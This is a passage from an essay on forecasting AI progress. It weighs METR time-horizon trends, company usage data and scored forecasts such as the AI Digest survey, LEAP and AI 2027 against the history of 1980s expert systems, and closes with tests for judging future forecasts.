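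But nobody knows whether 2,000 hours is the right target. Lifland and colleagues say it is unclear whether any finite length would correspond to fully automated coding. METR (2026) has argued that a machine with general human abilities would have no upper limit on its time horizon, so horizons should eventually grow faster than a steady doubling, but there is little data on how much faster. METR also has no tasks that involve repeated exchanges with a person, so it can't say whether a machine with a three-year horizon could do a three-year job alone or only with a manager's help.

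### Hand-written rules then, checkable tasks now

Language models don't depend on hand-written rules, so anyone who expects AI to stall now as it did in 1987 needs a new explanation.

One candidate is the supply of tasks with checkable answers. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics came from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever succeeded. This works well when a computer can check the result. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success is vague and may take years to show.

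Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports on two tests in METR's November update. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Companies' internal records suggest a larger gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an extrapolation of METR's trend with data OpenAI and Google released about their own use of AI. For September 2026, the extrapolation gave an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours. This was 133 times Naam's central estimate for real work at OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times his estimate for Google (about nine minutes). He also found that OpenAI's figure had grown much more slowly since June than the extrapolated trend.

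If 12 minutes is the right starting point, reaching 2,000 hours requires a 10,000-fold increase, or 13.3 doublings. That would take four years at the fastest pace METR has measured and nearly eight at the older pace. Naam discusses several objections to his comparison, including that Anthropic, which has published less, may be far ahead of the other two companies, and that some of the tasks in the companies' records may have been impossible for anyone. These objections could explain part of the gap, but to explain all of it they would have to account for a factor of more than a hundred.

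The closest parallel with the past is the risk of generalizing too far from a limited set of tasks. Researchers in the 1960s generalized from chess and logic to all other tasks. Forecasters who generalize from automatically scored software tasks may be repeating the error, although their sample is much broader and they are now testing whether the results hold for less tidy work.

### Money and secrecy

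Commercial incentives are, if anything, a bigger problem now. The people selling expert systems in the 1980s mostly promised products and revenue, whereas the heads of AI companies now give dates for human-level AI themselves. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that marketing was there from the start, and that the founders chose the field's name in 1955 to appeal to a funder and to group unrelated research problems together.

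A forecaster's motive to exaggerate is a reason to check the forecast, but it doesn't show in which direction the forecast is wrong. The best check so far comes from Todd, who in October 2026 compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Someone who heard them say "six months" and expected six to 18 months would have done well. Superforecasters, people with the best records in predicting political events, had much less to gain from hype, but they were further off, expecting slower progress than occurred.

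Secrecy does more damage because it prevents outsiders from checking the evidence. The short timelines that several forecasters adopted in November 2026 rely heavily on METR's estimate of the pace of AI research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders can't check how it reached them. R1 was easier to assess in this respect because John McDermott published how many orders it got wrong and why.

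### How recent forecasts have scored

Three sets of forecasts covering much of 2025 and 2026 have been scored. Epoch AI reviewed the answers of 421 people to a survey by AI Digest, most of them readers of its newsletter or followers online. The Forecasting Research Institute puts questions to AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public through its LEAP panel. The third set is the *AI 2027* scenario, which its creators graded in February 2026.

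| What people forecast | Forecaster | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, hard mathematics problems, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on Cybench, cybersecurity tasks, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 62% | 82% |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, software repairs, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 88% | 80.9% |
| The same, mid-2025 | *AI 2027* | 85% | 74.5% |
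| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 2% | 0.6% |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most of LEAP | 4% | 5.7% |
| 80% time horizon of three hours | Most of LEAP | End of 2026 | April 2026 |

The AI Digest respondents predicted most benchmark results well but expected only about half the revenue that the companies earned. They underestimated revenue even though their timelines were very short, with half expecting machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The LEAP panel expected even slower progress. Todd, a panelist who was more optimistic than most, predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. AI reached 94% by September 2026.

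*AI 2027* erred the other way, by predicting faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that progress on its quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July and gave a range of 70% to 90% in August.

The scenario, published in April 2025, had AI go from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, between 21 and 33 months later. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that period would start after 32 months and end after 51, so it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. This assumes a constant pace, but by November 2026 Lifland and colleagues believed that AI was speeding up its own development five months ahead of the scenario. That belief rests mainly on the METR estimate that outsiders can't reconstruct. Lifland and Kokotajlo were also grading their own predictions,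 although they published a spreadsheet with every one.

These results are less independent than they look, because the collections cover many of the same benchmarks and companies. One unusually fast year could make nearly everyone's forecasts too slow at once. Forecasters were also right about some things that they expected to change little. Most of Todd's fellow forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now, and he reports that there hasn't been one.

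### The mathematics forecast

The largest forecasting error seems to be in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each of these problems. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. He adds that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

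The researchers' median forecast was almost thirty years, but the solution, if it holds up, came after 21 months. If the chance of success were the same every year, that median would imply about 2.3% a year, or about 4% within 21 months. A confirmed solution therefore wouldn't refute their forecast by itself, but together with the other solved problems it would be strong evidence that they had misjudged how fast AI was improving. Todd did little better, giving a 7% chance by the end of 2027. When Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted something similar in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

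Simon and Newell's 1957 prediction about theorems was decades too early. Researchers in 2024 were forecasting nearly the same kind of milestone, and their dates now look too late, also by decades. But mathematics is unusually well suited to reinforcement learning because mathematicians can check a proof line by line. This error is therefore a poor measure of how wrong the same researchers are about when AI could run a school or manage a research group.

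### What short-range accuracy cannot show

In Epoch AI's review, people who expected machines to outdo workers at every task by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance. Some forecasters expect benchmark scores to rise quickly but human-level AI to take decades, because they think the benchmarks leave out most of what a job requires. A year of accurate benchmark forecasts can't show whether they are right.

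The same was true in the 1980s. R1 grew from 772 rules in 1980 to about 2,500 in 1984, doubling in a little over two years. Someone could have extended that trend and predicted the next year's total quite well, but this would not have been evidence that adding any number of rules would produce human-level AI.

In a separate study, Muehlhauser reviewed how well people had predicted events ten or more years ahead, and concluded that the evidence was too poor to show how feasible such forecasting is. Most of the old forecasts were too vague to score, and few came with probabilities. Even where someone had scored them, it was usually hard to tell whether the questions had been easy.

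Short-range results are more useful for ruling out assumptions behind a forecast. A person who expected AI to stall in 2025, or to take decades to solve important open problems in mathematics, has lost part of the case for a late date. If a forecast for 2027 depends on AI speeding up research this year, readers can also find out fairly soon whether it does.

### Five tests for a forecast

**Does the forecast define its milestone?** In July 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and the experts in Sydney said we were not. No measurement could settle this, because neither side had said what event would count as the singularity. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) records that in October Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put AGI two to three years away. To judge that forecast in 2029, readers will need to know what he counts as AGI. Even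 a careful definition may be hard to apply. The AI Futures Project's definition of an Automated Coder, for example, depends on a choice between programmers and AI that no company is likely to face.

**Does the forecast include a mechanism?** Good's 1962 forecast, which began with a machine as intelligent as a small lizard, did not. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) gives a fuller account, splitting the idea that AI will rapidly improve itself into three links: better AI does more research work, more research work increases total research effort even if computing power stays fixed, and more effort produces better AI. Davidson thought METR's report greatly strengthened the first link, but it changed his view of the second only slightly because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later. He therefore became much more confident that AI would soon automate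 AI research, but only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow.

Some forecasts made now can be checked along the way. In August 2025, Greenblatt looked back at an argument for very fast progress that year. If it had been right, AI might already have reached a 50% time horizon of eight hours. It hadn't, and he concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, and within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for a new model. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she treated that estimate cautiously because its plausible range ran from 5 to 66 hours, but she already thought her forecast was much too low.

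**How has the forecaster revised earlier dates?** A forecaster who has moved a date both earlier and later and explained why, as Kokotajlo and colleagues have, is easier to trust than one who keeps saying the event is the same number of years away without explanation. Readers should also check that the dates all refer to the same event, since Good's did not.

A forecast should specify what evidence would move its date. Almost nothing short of success could have changed McCarthy's range of five to 500 years. A forecast based on the length of tasks AI can complete should move later if the doubling time of that length returns to seven months, or if AI's 80% time horizon on real work at companies such as OpenAI is still close to 12 minutes at the end of 2027. It should move earlier if METR's staff begin to find AI-designed evaluations good enough to use.
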